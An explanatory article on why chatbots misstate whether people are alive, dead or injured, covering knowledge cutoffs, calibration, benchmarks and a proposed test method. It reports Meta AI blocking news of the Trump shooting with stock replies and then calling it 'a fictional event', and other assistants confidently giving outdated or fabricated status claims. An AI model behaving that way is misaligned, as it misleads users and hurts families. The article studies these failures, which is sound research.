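# Stale knowledge and false confidence about who is alive, dead or injured

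## Questions about a person's condition, and why chatbots get them wrong

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which learn about the world from text written before a certain date. When people ask a chatbot whether someone is alive, dead, injured, ill, missing or in custody, its answer is a status claim (a statement about a person's present condition), which can be years out of date without any sign that it is.

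Pope Francis died on April 21, 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him the following month. On May 28, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT in Swedish, "Who is the Pope?", and it answered that Francis was the current leader of the Roman Catholic Church. Google's Gemini gave the Dutch broadcaster NOS the same name a day later, and Microsoft's Copilot did so on May 30. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the next line, citing the same Dutch Wikipedia page for both.

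These answers come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the same 30 questions, which the organizers had drawn from real audience searches. They asked each question in a new chat, with a short prefix requesting the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The assistants, all of which could search the web, answered between May 24 and June 10, 2025. Without knowing which assistant had produced which answer, 271 journalists rated 2,709 of them for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so later news didn't count against it.

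The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. In 20% they found a significant problem with accuracy, and outdated information was one of the most common kinds. These rates cover all the news questions, and there is no separate rate for claims about a person's condition. The Pope question alone should have produced about 92 answers, since there were 23 sets from each of the four assistants, counting Yle's two languages separately. The study gives three wrong answers as examples but no full count. The organizers did not choose questions to trick the assistants, and they had to settle the list well in advance, which excluded most breaking news. Someone who asks about a shooting an hour after it happened is at greater risk of a wrong answer than these broadcasters were.

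An earlier round of BBC tests found a similar mistake. Nieman Lab reported that in December 2024, ChatGPT described Ismail Haniyeh as part of Hamas's leadership, five months after he was assassinated in Iran.

Chatbots make the same mistakes about injuries. On July 13, 2024, a gunman shot and wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Two weeks later, people were posting screenshots in which Meta AI, the assistant from Facebook's parent company, declined to discuss the shooting or denied it. Cercone and Swann (2024) looked into the screenshots for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In one, the assistant declined to answer a question about the attempt on Trump's life, then answered at length about Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, which had begun eight days after the shooting. In another, a user asked why there was so much about Harris and so little about the shooting, and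 the assistant replied that the campaign was real and the assassination attempt "a fictional event". When three PolitiFact staff members tried the same prompts on July 29 and 30, all three got a summary of the shooting, though one was also told that Harris had not announced a run.

Meta published its explanation on July 30 in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, by Kaplan (2024), its vice president of global policy. Kaplan wrote that chatbots have trouble with events that come after their training data, and that breaking news also brings confusion and conspiracy theories, in this case including claims that the attempt never happened. Meta had therefore programmed the assistant to give a stock reply instead of an answer, and Kaplan conceded that it should have changed this sooner. In "a small number of cases" the assistant denied the event anyway, which Kaplan attributed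 to hallucination, the industry's word for fluent output with no basis in fact.

This explanation combines several separate failures, and "hallucination" describes the result without explaining its cause. The answers about Harris show that the assistant had access to material from late July, presumably through search, so its training cutoff cannot fully explain the errors. The "fictional event" reply more likely arose because the block kept out news of the shooting and the model, when asked about it, generated a plausible-sounding reason for the gap. The refusals also did damage, as some users took them for a cover-up and Trump urged his followers to "go after Meta and Google," which he accused of trying to rig the election.

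Chatbots have become better at news since then. Between February 9 and 22, 2026, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou put 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories to six commercial chatbots. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right in a multiple-choice format. Accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower in free-form answers, which are what users actually get. Staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The first report of this benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, still found outdated information presented as current. In the Reuters Institute's yearly survey, 7% of respondents used chatbots for news in 2025, which rose to 10% a year later according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service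 media* (2026).

### How a model learns a fact and keeps it too long

Developers train a language model by running an enormous amount of text through a network and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The model picks up facts through these adjustments. If thousands of pages continue the words "the current pope is" with "Francis", the parameters shift until the model gives "Francis" a high probability there. The dates of those pages tend to get lost in training. "Current" in an article from 2016 refers to 2016, but it strengthens the same prediction as it would in an article from 2024.

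A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data end. Developers usually publish this date, which is called the stated cutoff. Tests often show that a model's factual knowledge thins out earlier, partly because people have had less time to write about the most recent months. The date found by testing is the measured cutoff. After training, the model's parameters don't change until the developer trains it again. In 2027, a model whose data end in March 2025 will still name Francis as the pope unless it gets newer information from an outside source.

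Researchers use the term "temporal misalignment" for the gap between the period that a model's training data describe and the time of the question. Two papers from 2021 prompted most of the work on it. *Mind the Gap*, by Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, tested models trained on text up to September 2017. They got steadily worse at predicting the news of 2018 and 2019, with the fastest decline on names and numbers, and larger models declined just the same. One of the names on which the model did badly was "Khashoggi", after the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered in October 2018. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, by Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, measured the loss in performance on eight tasks. Over five years, the loss was as much as 40 points for identifying a politician's party from a tweet and as little as 1 point for predicting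 the rating in a restaurant review.

The usual remedy is retrieval. Before the model answers, the system fetches documents, mostly through a web search, and adds them to the text the model reads with the question. This works because models are good at copying from text in front of them. Lazaridou and colleagues measured this ability on words that had become common only after training ended. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Perplexity was about 695 at a new word's first appearance in an article and 76 at its second, provided the first was still within the stretch of text the model could take in. If it was not, the figure was above 2,700. A newly fetched obituary can likewise help a model answer whether someone is alive. But retrieval does not change the model's parameters, which still contain the old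 fact.

Even with search, a system will sometimes lack the answer, and then its confidence matters. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. Suppose a model answers "alive" for each of 1,000 people, with 99% confidence each time. If it is well calibrated, about ten of them are dead. If forty have died since the training cutoff, the model is overconfident, and the gap grows each month it stays in use because more people die while the model stays the same. A model that was well calibrated when its training data ended may therefore be poorly calibrated a year later.

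The assistants in the EBU and BBC study almost never declined to answer for lack of knowledge. They refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the first BBC round, and at least one of those refusals looks like a block on a sensitive topic, because Copilot would not discuss a well-known Norwegian abuse case. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, found that the share of questions chatbots left unanswered in its tests fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, and linked the decline to the spread of live web search. OpenAI researchers have pointed to a second cause, which is that the usual training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

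### What is different about death and injury

Most facts that go stale can change more than once, as when a player moves to one club and then another. Death is permanent, so a true statement that someone has died stays true, and a model's memory of it doesn't need updating. A model's memory that someone is alive becomes weaker evidence with each day past the training cutoff. Injuries come without warning and, unlike death, are mostly over within days or weeks, so a report that someone is in the hospital will usually be out of date before any developer can train a model on it. Disappearance and custody can last anywhere from a few hours to decades.

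The text is also lopsided, because nearly everything people write about a person before that person's death presents them as living. For twelve years, news stories and reference works described Francis as the pope, in the present tense. Even a model with training data to the end of April 2025 would have had only nine days of pages about his death. A pope's death at least gets heavy coverage. For a retired chemist or a character actor, there may be only a few obituaries and a changed line in an encyclopedia, while hundreds of older pages stay online unchanged. A search engine can return those pages years later, so the imbalance affects retrieval as well as training.

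A wrong answer about a death can hurt the family, whereas one about a trade deal mostly misinforms the person who asked. A chatbot may tell people that a living relative has died, or talk about a dead one as if they were still alive. Smaller errors hurt too. In the first BBC round, according to Nieman Lab, Perplexity gave the wrong date for the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley and misquoted what Liam Payne's family had said after the singer died. These errors are hard for readers to catch. Journalists in the EBU and BBC study reported that fully checking a single answer could take hours, and in separate BBC research just over a third of British adults said they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately.

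### Calling the dead alive and the living dead

A false-alive error presents a dead person as alive or an injured person as unharmed. The answers about Francis, Haniyeh and Trump are all examples. The error can be implicit, since listing Haniyeh among the leaders of Hamas implies that he is alive. A false-dead error presents a living person as dead or an unharmed person as harmed. Saying that someone is still in intensive care, weeks after they recovered and went home, is closer to a false-dead error.

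False-alive and false-dead errors tend to have different origins. A false-alive error is the default when a chatbot answers from memory and has nothing newer to correct it. A false-dead error generally has an outside cause, such as a hoax among the search results or an obituary for someone of the same name. The question itself can be the cause, if a user asks "When did X die?" about a living person. Such a question rests on a false premise, and chatbots handle false premises badly. In the Stanford HAI test, researchers added one wrong detail to each of a set of news questions. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but on the altered ones the best, Grok 4, scored 70%, and GPT-5 scored 19%. The test was not about deaths in particular, but a question that wrongly assumes a death has the same structure.

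Chatbots should not simply distrust their users more, because they also reject premises that are true. Asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini told two of the broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study that this had not happened, and suggested that they might be thinking of science fiction. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Meta AI made the same error about a shooting, rejecting a true premise because it had no memory of the event.

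A chatbot that answers "alive" about everybody will never call a living person dead, but it will miss every death. If it instead reports a death whenever there is a rumor of one, it will rarely miss a real death but will call some living people dead. It can avoid both errors by adding to every answer that the person may have died since, but that makes it useless to someone asking about a healthy thirty-year-old.

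### Four points of failure

A chatbot with web search can go wrong in what it remembers, in deciding whether to search, in reading sources, or in wording the answer. Its memory fails when a death happened after the training cutoff, or happened earlier but too little was written about it. The other steps can work around this gap when answering, but they can't correct the memory itself.

In many systems the model decides whether to search, and a question with a famous answer does not seem to need a search. Gemini's reply to NOS about the pope cited no page and recommended looking on the broadcaster's site for articles about "Pope Francis". Gemini could search, but its answer reads as if it came from memory. Several chatbots seem to have failed in the same way in January 2026, when they denied that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela.

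When a chatbot does search, the results may be irrelevant, old or false. ChatGPT's answer to Yle cited the Wikipedia article about Yle, which has nothing on the pope, probably because the prompt's prefix asked for Yle's reporting. In a reply to the BBC about bird flu, Copilot relied on a 2006 article to describe a vaccine trial as under way. Suzgun and Zou sorted the 1,497 wrong answers in their test by cause. In 38.8% the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had answered from a related page with different facts. For a question about a person's condition, that page could easily be a profile from the year before. Stanford HAI reports that when the chatbots found the right source, they almost always drew the right answer from it. Copilot's answer about Francis is an exception, because it cited the same page for his papacy and for the date of his death.

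False sources are a separate problem, especially in the first hours after an attack. When the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, chatbots passed on conflicting reports about the killing. They do better with established falsehoods. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This result may not carry over to breaking news about a person's death, because a propaganda story that fact-checkers have already debunked is easier to reject than a rumor twenty minutes old.

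Wording can make an answer wrong even after a good search, or keep it accurate after a poor one. A model with data up to March 2025 can't support the claim "Francis is the pope". It can support "Francis was pope as of March 2025", a dated statement, meaning one that includes the time for which it holds, and this was still true after he died. The date also has to be right, and models are unreliable here too. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) documents cases in which they gave a correct answer with a wrong date, such as the right status for an entry on UNESCO's heritage list but the wrong month. Full Fact uses one criterion for whether an answer is current and the model flags knowledge that may be stale, and another for whether the answer conveys uncertainty and names its sources. A BBC journalist who rated one of Gemini's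 answers found that it lacked a plain "we don't know".

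## Finding out how far a model's knowledge of deaths reaches

OpenAI gives June 1, 2024, as GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, but the model seems to know of few deaths from the months just before that date. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a database drawn entirely from GPT-4.1's memory. The database's makers asked the model for facts about one subject, then about every name in its answers, and continued until they had about 100 million statements, covering 1.2 million people among other subjects. Only 232 of the statements put a death in 2024. The monthly count dropped steeply over the year, with fewer than 20 from June on.

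The questioning probably missed some deaths that the model knew of, and 19% of the statements about people were false in a sample that Ghosh and colleagues checked. Even so, 232 is a small number. If only one in ten of those 1.2 million people was alive at the start of 2024, and 1% of the living died each year, about 500 would have died before June.

### Why the stated cutoff is too late

When a developer stops collecting data, people have barely begun to write about the latest months. A death brings news reports within hours and obituaries within days, but court cases, biographies and anniversary articles come much later. In the GPT-4.1 database, the number of dated facts per year is highest for 2020, four years before the stated cutoff.

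Some developers acknowledge that a model's knowledge can thin out before its training data ends. Anthropic's *Models overview*, a page of technical documentation, has listed for each model a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were July 2025 and January 2025. In a version of the page from spring 2026, they were January 2026 and August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6, but both were January 2026 for Opus 4.7. The reliable knowledge cutoff is the better date to plan with, but it is a single date for all subjects, and knowledge of little-known people's deaths may well end sooner.

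Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the measured cutoff in *Dated Data*, calling it the "effective cutoff". They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and computed a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each version. They then dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and averaged the rest by month. The measured cutoff is the month with the lowest average, when Wikipedia's text best matches the model.

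For Pythia, an open model, the method correctly gave a date of March 2020, the month of the Wikipedia copy in its training set, which was counted three times. For RedPajama, it gave mid-2019, even though the training set included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training set for the cause and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Most of this older text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use in bulk. A new release of the archive contains many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites.

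Developers try to delete duplicates, but their programs miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbering. Falcon's web dataset excludes everything from wikipedia.org, yet a model trained on that dataset alone still matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020. Deleting duplicates can also make a model's knowledge older. When Pythia's developers trained a version on deduplicated data, the newest copy lost its threefold weight and the measured cutoff moved earlier.

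Old copies of a biography matter here because editors change "is" to "was" when its subject dies. Suppose a training set has nine copies of an actor's biography and only the last dates from after the death. The model then trains on eight copies that describe the actor as alive. Obituaries don't have this problem, because a newspaper publishes each one once, after the death. Cheng and colleagues also tested their method on New York Times articles, where the measured cutoff matched the end of the training data. A model can therefore have the obituary in its training data and still favor the present tense of the older biographies. Training on text labeled with its date is one attempt to help models distinguish the older biographies from the newer obituary.

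The perplexity method has two drawbacks for studying what a model knows about deaths. It needs the probabilities the model assigns to each token in a text, which the makers of commercial models often don't provide. It also measures how well the model predicts the wording of whole pages, and a model can predict most of a page well but miss the one word that changed when someone died.

### Famous and obscure deaths

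The amount of text written about a death depends on who died. In *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media*, West, Leskovec and Potts (2021) tracked mentions of 2,362 public figures who died between 2009 and 2014, from a year before each death to a year after it. For the median person, mentions in English-language news peaked at about 95 times their level before the death. They were nearly back to that level after about 30 days, and over the rest of the year the median person got no more coverage than before.

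West and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the average curve. On day *t* after a death, the share of documents that mention the person is

S(t) = a·t^(−b) + c,

where c is a constant level close to the person's coverage before death, and the first term is the burst of attention that the death causes. For news, b is 1.34, and the burst falls below c after 14 days. From these values one can work out that the burst, added up over the first year, is worth about three and a half months of the person's ordinary coverage. (The curve is an average of logarithms, so it describes a typical person and not the total volume of text.) Someone who had been in the news for thirty years leaves about a hundred times as much text from before the death as the burst adds.

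This average covers very different cases. West and colleagues sorted the news curves into four patterns:

- 62% of the people had the usual short burst.
- 28% had only a faint one, so their deaths passed almost unnoticed.
- 7%, most of them already popular, had a large burst and a lasting rise.
- 3% had been extremely prominent, and coverage of them declined after the burst.

Among the 870 people with full biographical data, the gains were largest for well-known English speakers who died young and of unnatural causes. In the long run, artists gained most and leaders least. A model is therefore more likely to miss the death of an elderly person from outside the English-speaking world who died of natural causes. The sample excludes very obscure people because West and colleagues required a minimum of coverage before death.

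In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), three models gave the right living status for 95% to 97% of the public figures they recognized. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, recognized 95% of the best-known group and 89% of the least-known. These percentages do not show how well a model knows about recent deaths. If most people on such a list are living, or died long ago, a model could miss every death of the past year and still score above 95%. Measuring the cutoff requires sorting the deaths by date.

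### Finding the breakpoint with dated questions

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cutoff by asking models about dated events, which works for any model that answers questions. The researchers began with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped each day's items by topic, and kept stories that ten outlets on average had covered. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then drafted some 8,400 questions from these stories. Many of the drafts were useless because a model could answer them without knowing about the event, as with the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. The researchers checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713 questions, roughly seven a week, about things nobody could have predicted. Their examples of suitable questions include the date the actor Adan Canto died and the name of the man shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024 (Brian Thompson,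 the head of UnitedHealthcare).

Each model got the same prompt, which told it to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. DeepSeek-V3 then graded each answer from 0 to 2 by how closely it matched the reference answer. On 500 questions its grades agreed well with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

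The researchers put the grades in order of event date and looked for breakpoints, the dates at which a model's average score shifts abruptly. They used an algorithm called PELT, which splits the series into segments so that the scores in each segment stay close to that segment's average. More segments always fit better, so the algorithm keeps a breakpoint only if it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty. The researchers therefore didn't have to choose the number of breakpoints in advance. The following table gives the results for seven models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

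| Model | Stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Breakpoints | Refusals after the last breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 | 96% |
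| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

The developer's stated cutoff is about right for Grok 4 and GPT-4o but ten months too late for GPT-OSS-120B. The dates that models give for their own cutoffs are less accurate, and GPT-OSS-120B gave one almost three years before the date OpenAI states.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two breakpoints were trained in separate phases, with less data on the later period. This may be true of some, but 13 of the models, from nine developers, have a breakpoint between February 12 and 26, 2023, and so many training schedules are unlikely to have coincided to within two weeks. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web may have offered less usable text about later events. A sample of deaths can produce a false breakpoint in the same way, if the people who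 died in one month happen to be more obscure than those who died the month before.

Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99% of the questions about events after the breakpoint, while Gemma 3 4B refused 13% and got most of the others wrong. A model like Gemma is more dangerous for claims about who is alive, dead or injured, because it keeps answering after its knowledge has run out. A high refusal rate can make the breakpoint harder to measure, because a developer may have trained a model to decline questions about events after some date even though the model has data on them. Pęzik and colleagues therefore report refusals next to the scores.

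Pęzik and colleagues warn that their grader could give a high score to a false-alive error because it sounds reasonable. For example, the boxer George Foreman died on March 21, 2025, but a model with older data, asked for the date of his death, might reply, "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025". They think this happens too rarely to move a breakpoint. In one model they examined, 20 of 252 answers about events after the cutoff got full marks, through lucky guesses or grading errors. But their benchmark covers all kinds of news, and in a test made up only of deaths, "still alive" would be the most common wrong answer.

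### Knowledge and claims of knowledge

Asking a model whether it knows what happened to someone would be much easier. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's claims to know something are reliable in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026: monthly statistics, share prices and interest rate decisions. In one task, a model had to pick the correct value from a few options. In another, each option appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once with an admission that it was a guess.

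Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on financial figures fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, though its responses still indicated knowledge of them until the first quarter of 2023. Its stated cutoff is December 2023. *LLMLagBench* reports drops in the same model's knowledge of news events in February and September 2023, about two years later than for financial figures. A model's cutoff therefore depends on the subject, and none of these dates can be assumed to apply to deaths. The cutoff for celebrity deaths is probably closer to the one for news events, while the cutoff for people with one short obituary may be closer to the one for financial figures.

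Some models claim to know less than they do. GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the facts that count as tests of knowledge, but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. When it said it didn't know, it was still right 61% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. An "I don't know" from such a model is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. If deaths work the same way, a chatbot may say it can't tell whether someone has died but pick "dead" when it has to choose. GPT-5's knowledge and its claims both ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff. Of the facts it said it didn't know, it was right on 75% of those from before that point and 33% of those from after.

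Many monthly figures hardly change, so a model can score well by repeating last month's value. This would have worked for 47% of the numerical facts, and Qian and colleagues left those out when they measured knowledge. The Federal Reserve kept its rate unchanged in 78% of the months, so they computed accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged rates and averaged the three. A model that always answers "unchanged" then scores one third. Any test on deaths has the same problem because "alive" usually remains the right answer, and the test must not reward a model for always giving it.

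### Which year a model takes to be the present

A model can identify its cutoff correctly and still be wrong about how long ago it was. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding out what year a model treats as the present. One is to ask it for the current year, and the other is to look at which verb tense it uses for different years. For example, a model continues "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". The year implied by the model's grammar is the first one for which the present and future forms together are more likely than the past forms.

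Across 13 base models (models trained on raw text but not yet trained as assistants), the implied year was on average about ten months away from the end of the training data. Perplexity estimates by the method of Cheng and colleagues were off by 2.7 years. Van Adrichem and colleagues count the smaller error as an improvement, and it is one for finding out when the data ended. But a perplexity estimate years before the end of the data may correctly identify which version of Wikipedia the model has absorbed, and that version matters more for whether the model knows about a death.

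The stated year comes from a later stage of training. During pre-training, two sizes of the open model OLMo 2 typically gave years between 2011 and 2016, depending on the wording. After training on sample conversations, both gave 2023 regardless of the wording. The researchers then intervened in one of the networks to see how it arrives at the verb tense and the stated year. They could change the tense by swapping a small part of the internal activity at the year's last token, much as others have done with stored facts, but they found no consistent pathway for the stated year.

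Because the two are separate, correcting one does not correct the other. When the researchers put a different year in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the stated year changed to match in 94.6% of cases, but the implied year did so in only 1.7%. Further training on examples with shifted dates moved the implied year to the target in one of eight models. Many developers put today's date in the system prompt. A chatbot given the date this way will state the right year if asked, but it may still write about people in the tense that was right when its training data ended. The point about people is an inference, because the researchers tested verbs that came after a year, not sentences about people.

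A date in the prompt does help some newer models give current facts. *ViAdminShift* (2026) is a benchmark on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units into others. When asked about units that had been absorbed, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89% to 100% of the time, although many of them had knowledge of the reform. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did so 6% to 70% of the time, and 0% to 38% of the time when the system prompt included a date after the reform.

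The same benchmark shows how much the wording of a question can distort a measurement. Most of the models that know about the reform still give an outdated answer to a plain question, which makes them look out of date. The same models look up to date when the question names the reform, but this overstates what an ordinary user gets. Similarly, a model may say that X is alive when asked "Is X alive?" but give the correct date when asked "When did X die?"

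### What a model stores about a death

A model's memory of when someone died may be vague, even if the death came long before the cutoff. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) told four models to play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993. They asked each character who was US president in various years, up to 30 years before and after the character's death. They expected a model to answer for years when the character was alive and decline for later years, because the dead can't know later presidents.

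The models rarely declined to answer. For questions about the time after the death, Llama 3.1 8B abstained in 18.7% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 9.6%, and the other two in under 3%. Llama often abstained and answered in the same response. In one response as Marie Curie, Llama wrote that she didn't know who the 46th president was, then that her husband had told her it was Joe Biden. Bai and colleagues grant that some users may prefer a character who knows everything, so answering is not always a mistake. The gradual rise in abstention in Llama and Claude over the years around the death is more revealing, because a model that had an exact year of death and applied it would have changed its behavior at that year.

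To look for the cause, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. On an ordinary prompt about a person, a probe could tell whether Llama was dealing with a dead or a living person almost every time. When the prompt was "You are" followed by the name, accuracy fell to about 85%. Other probes tried to read whether the person was alive in a given year. They did worse the closer that year was to the death, with or without role-play. Direct questions gave a similar picture:

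| Question to Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary question | In role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person dead or alive? | 100% correct | 88.9% correct |
| In which year did the person die? | about 91% correct | 84% correct |

These people were famous and died decades ago, so their deaths should be among the easiest for a model to recall. If Llama can't recall the year with confidence for them, it is unlikely to do better on a death mentioned on only a few pages from the last months of its training data. The experiment also suggests that a model can learn that someone is dead without learning when they died. A test of dates alone will therefore underestimate how many deaths a model has learned about.

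Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, used this difference in a contest on extracting facts from language models. The contest allowed models of up to 32 billion parameters and barred search and further training. One task was to name the city in which a person had died. About 40% of the people were still alive, so the correct answer for them was no city.

Khalil and Mourad used the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B and first checked whether each person was dead. They gave the model ten completed examples, half of them about living people, in the form "As of 1 July 2026, X is alive" or "dead", and let it complete the same sentence for the person they were checking. They did this 16 times. If all 16 completions were "alive", the system named no city. Otherwise, it named a city if at least 40% of 128 further samples agreed on it.

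The check raised the score on this task by 0.030 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and precision reached 0.900. Across the whole contest, the score for knowing when to give no answer rose from 0.773 to 0.798. The gain came from preventing an error that repeated sampling cannot catch by itself, in which the model repeatedly names the same city for someone who is alive. The check prevents these false-dead errors but not false-alive errors, because the model should be expected to answer "alive" sixteen times out of sixteen for a person who died after its training data ended. Google gives August 2024 as the training cutoff for Gemma 3, nearly two years before the date in the prompt.

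The choice of a base model mattered more than the check. Khalil and Mourad's best system using the chat version of the same model scored 0.568 over all tasks, compared with 0.684 for the base model. On cities of death, it scored 0.480, compared with 0.570. They call this loss the "instruction tax", because it appears after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. To test whether the chat version could still produce the facts if given a different kind of prompt, they gave both versions the same unfinished sentences about the areas of places. The right answer appeared at least once among the base model's samples for 95% of the places, but among the chat version's for only 69%, which suggests that some facts had become very hard to get out of the chat version at all.

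The size of the loss depends on how the developer tunes the model. With the rest of the system held constant, the chat version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.085 lower than its base version, while the two versions of Gemma 2 27B scored the same. Four pairs of models are too few for a general rule, but they show that a cutoff measured on a base model may not hold for the chatbot built on it.

### Measuring the cutoff for deaths

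None of these studies gives a knowledge cutoff for deaths, but together they provide most of what is needed to measure one. The test below covers only the model's memory, with web search turned off. Testing a complete chatbot requires a separate test set.

1. **Choose the people.** For every month from three years before the stated cutoff up to the present, list people who died in that month, and match each with a living person of similar age, occupation and fame. Measure fame by mentions in the year before the death and leave out the last month, as West and colleagues did, because an expected death can raise coverage. Divide the list into at least three bands of fame, so that a month with many obscure deaths does not look like a gap in the model's knowledge. With 100 people in a group, the standard error of a share near 50% is 5 percentage points, and with 25 people it is 10. For the most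 famous band, it may be necessary to combine several months.

2. **Test the released model.** Use the version and the system prompt that users get. Run everything once with today's date in the prompt and once without it.

3. **Ask in two ways.** Put "Is X alive?" and "When did X die?" in separate chats, for the living as well as the dead, and repeat each several times. Add a year of birth and an occupation to the name. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 66% of slightly altered names for the public figure they resembled.

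4. **Grade against a record of deaths.** Sort the answers into "dead", "alive" and "no answer", and compare them with the record by a fixed rule. "Still alive" is always wrong for someone who has died, however reasonable it sounds. Score the date of death separately.

5. **Correct for guessing.** For each month and band, take the share of dead people whom the model calls dead and subtract the share of their living counterparts whom it also calls dead. A model that answers "alive" about everybody scores zero, and so does one that answers "dead" about everybody.

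6. **Find the cutoff.** Average the scores over two quarters at a time. Then take the last quarter in which the average stays above half its level for the oldest deaths in the test. This adapts the rule of Qian and colleagues, who used the midpoint between a model's earlier accuracy and chance. Try a threshold of one third as well. In their study this moved GPT-5's cutoff by a quarter at most, but the gap between GPT-4o's knowledge and its claims grew from one quarter to six.

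A model's score on older deaths needs reporting along with its cutoff date. Suppose a model scores 0.95 on older deaths of famous people and 0.50 on those of obscure people, and both scores fall by half for deaths in March 2026. The cutoff is the same for both groups, but the model misses about half of the obscure people's deaths even from years before it.

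## Estimating the chance that a person's condition has changed

Once developers know the measured cutoff for deaths, they can use a person's age to estimate the chance that the person has died since. Demographers do this with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a current condition will end. For a living person, it is the chance that someone of that age will die within the next year.

To be alive after several years, a person has to survive each one in turn, so the yearly chances multiply:

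S(t) = (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₜ)

Here S(t) is the chance of still being alive after *t* years, q₁ is the chance of dying in the first year, and q₂ is the chance of dying in the second year for someone who survived the first.

Governments publish life tables, which give the chance of dying within a year at each age. In the US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses death rates from 2023, a man's chance is 0.26% at 35, 1.1% at 60, 5.6% at 80 and 16% at 90.

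Suppose someone asks about a man who was 80 at the measured cutoff, 18 months ago. His chance of dying was 5.56% in the first year and 6.18% in the second. His chance of surviving the extra half-year can be estimated as the square root of the second year's survival chance, √0.9382 ≈ 0.9686. His chance of still being alive is therefore 0.9444 × 0.9686 ≈ 0.915, and the chance that he has died is 8.5%. For a man of 35, the same calculation gives a 0.39% chance of having died. The following table adds other ages and a gap of five years.

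| Age at the cutoff | Man, dead after 18 months | Woman, dead after 18 months | Man, dead after 5 years | Woman, dead after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.39% | 0.18% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 60 | 1.7% | 1.1% | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| 80 | 8.5% | 6.3% | 30% | 23% |
| 90 | 24% | 19% | 67% | 59% |

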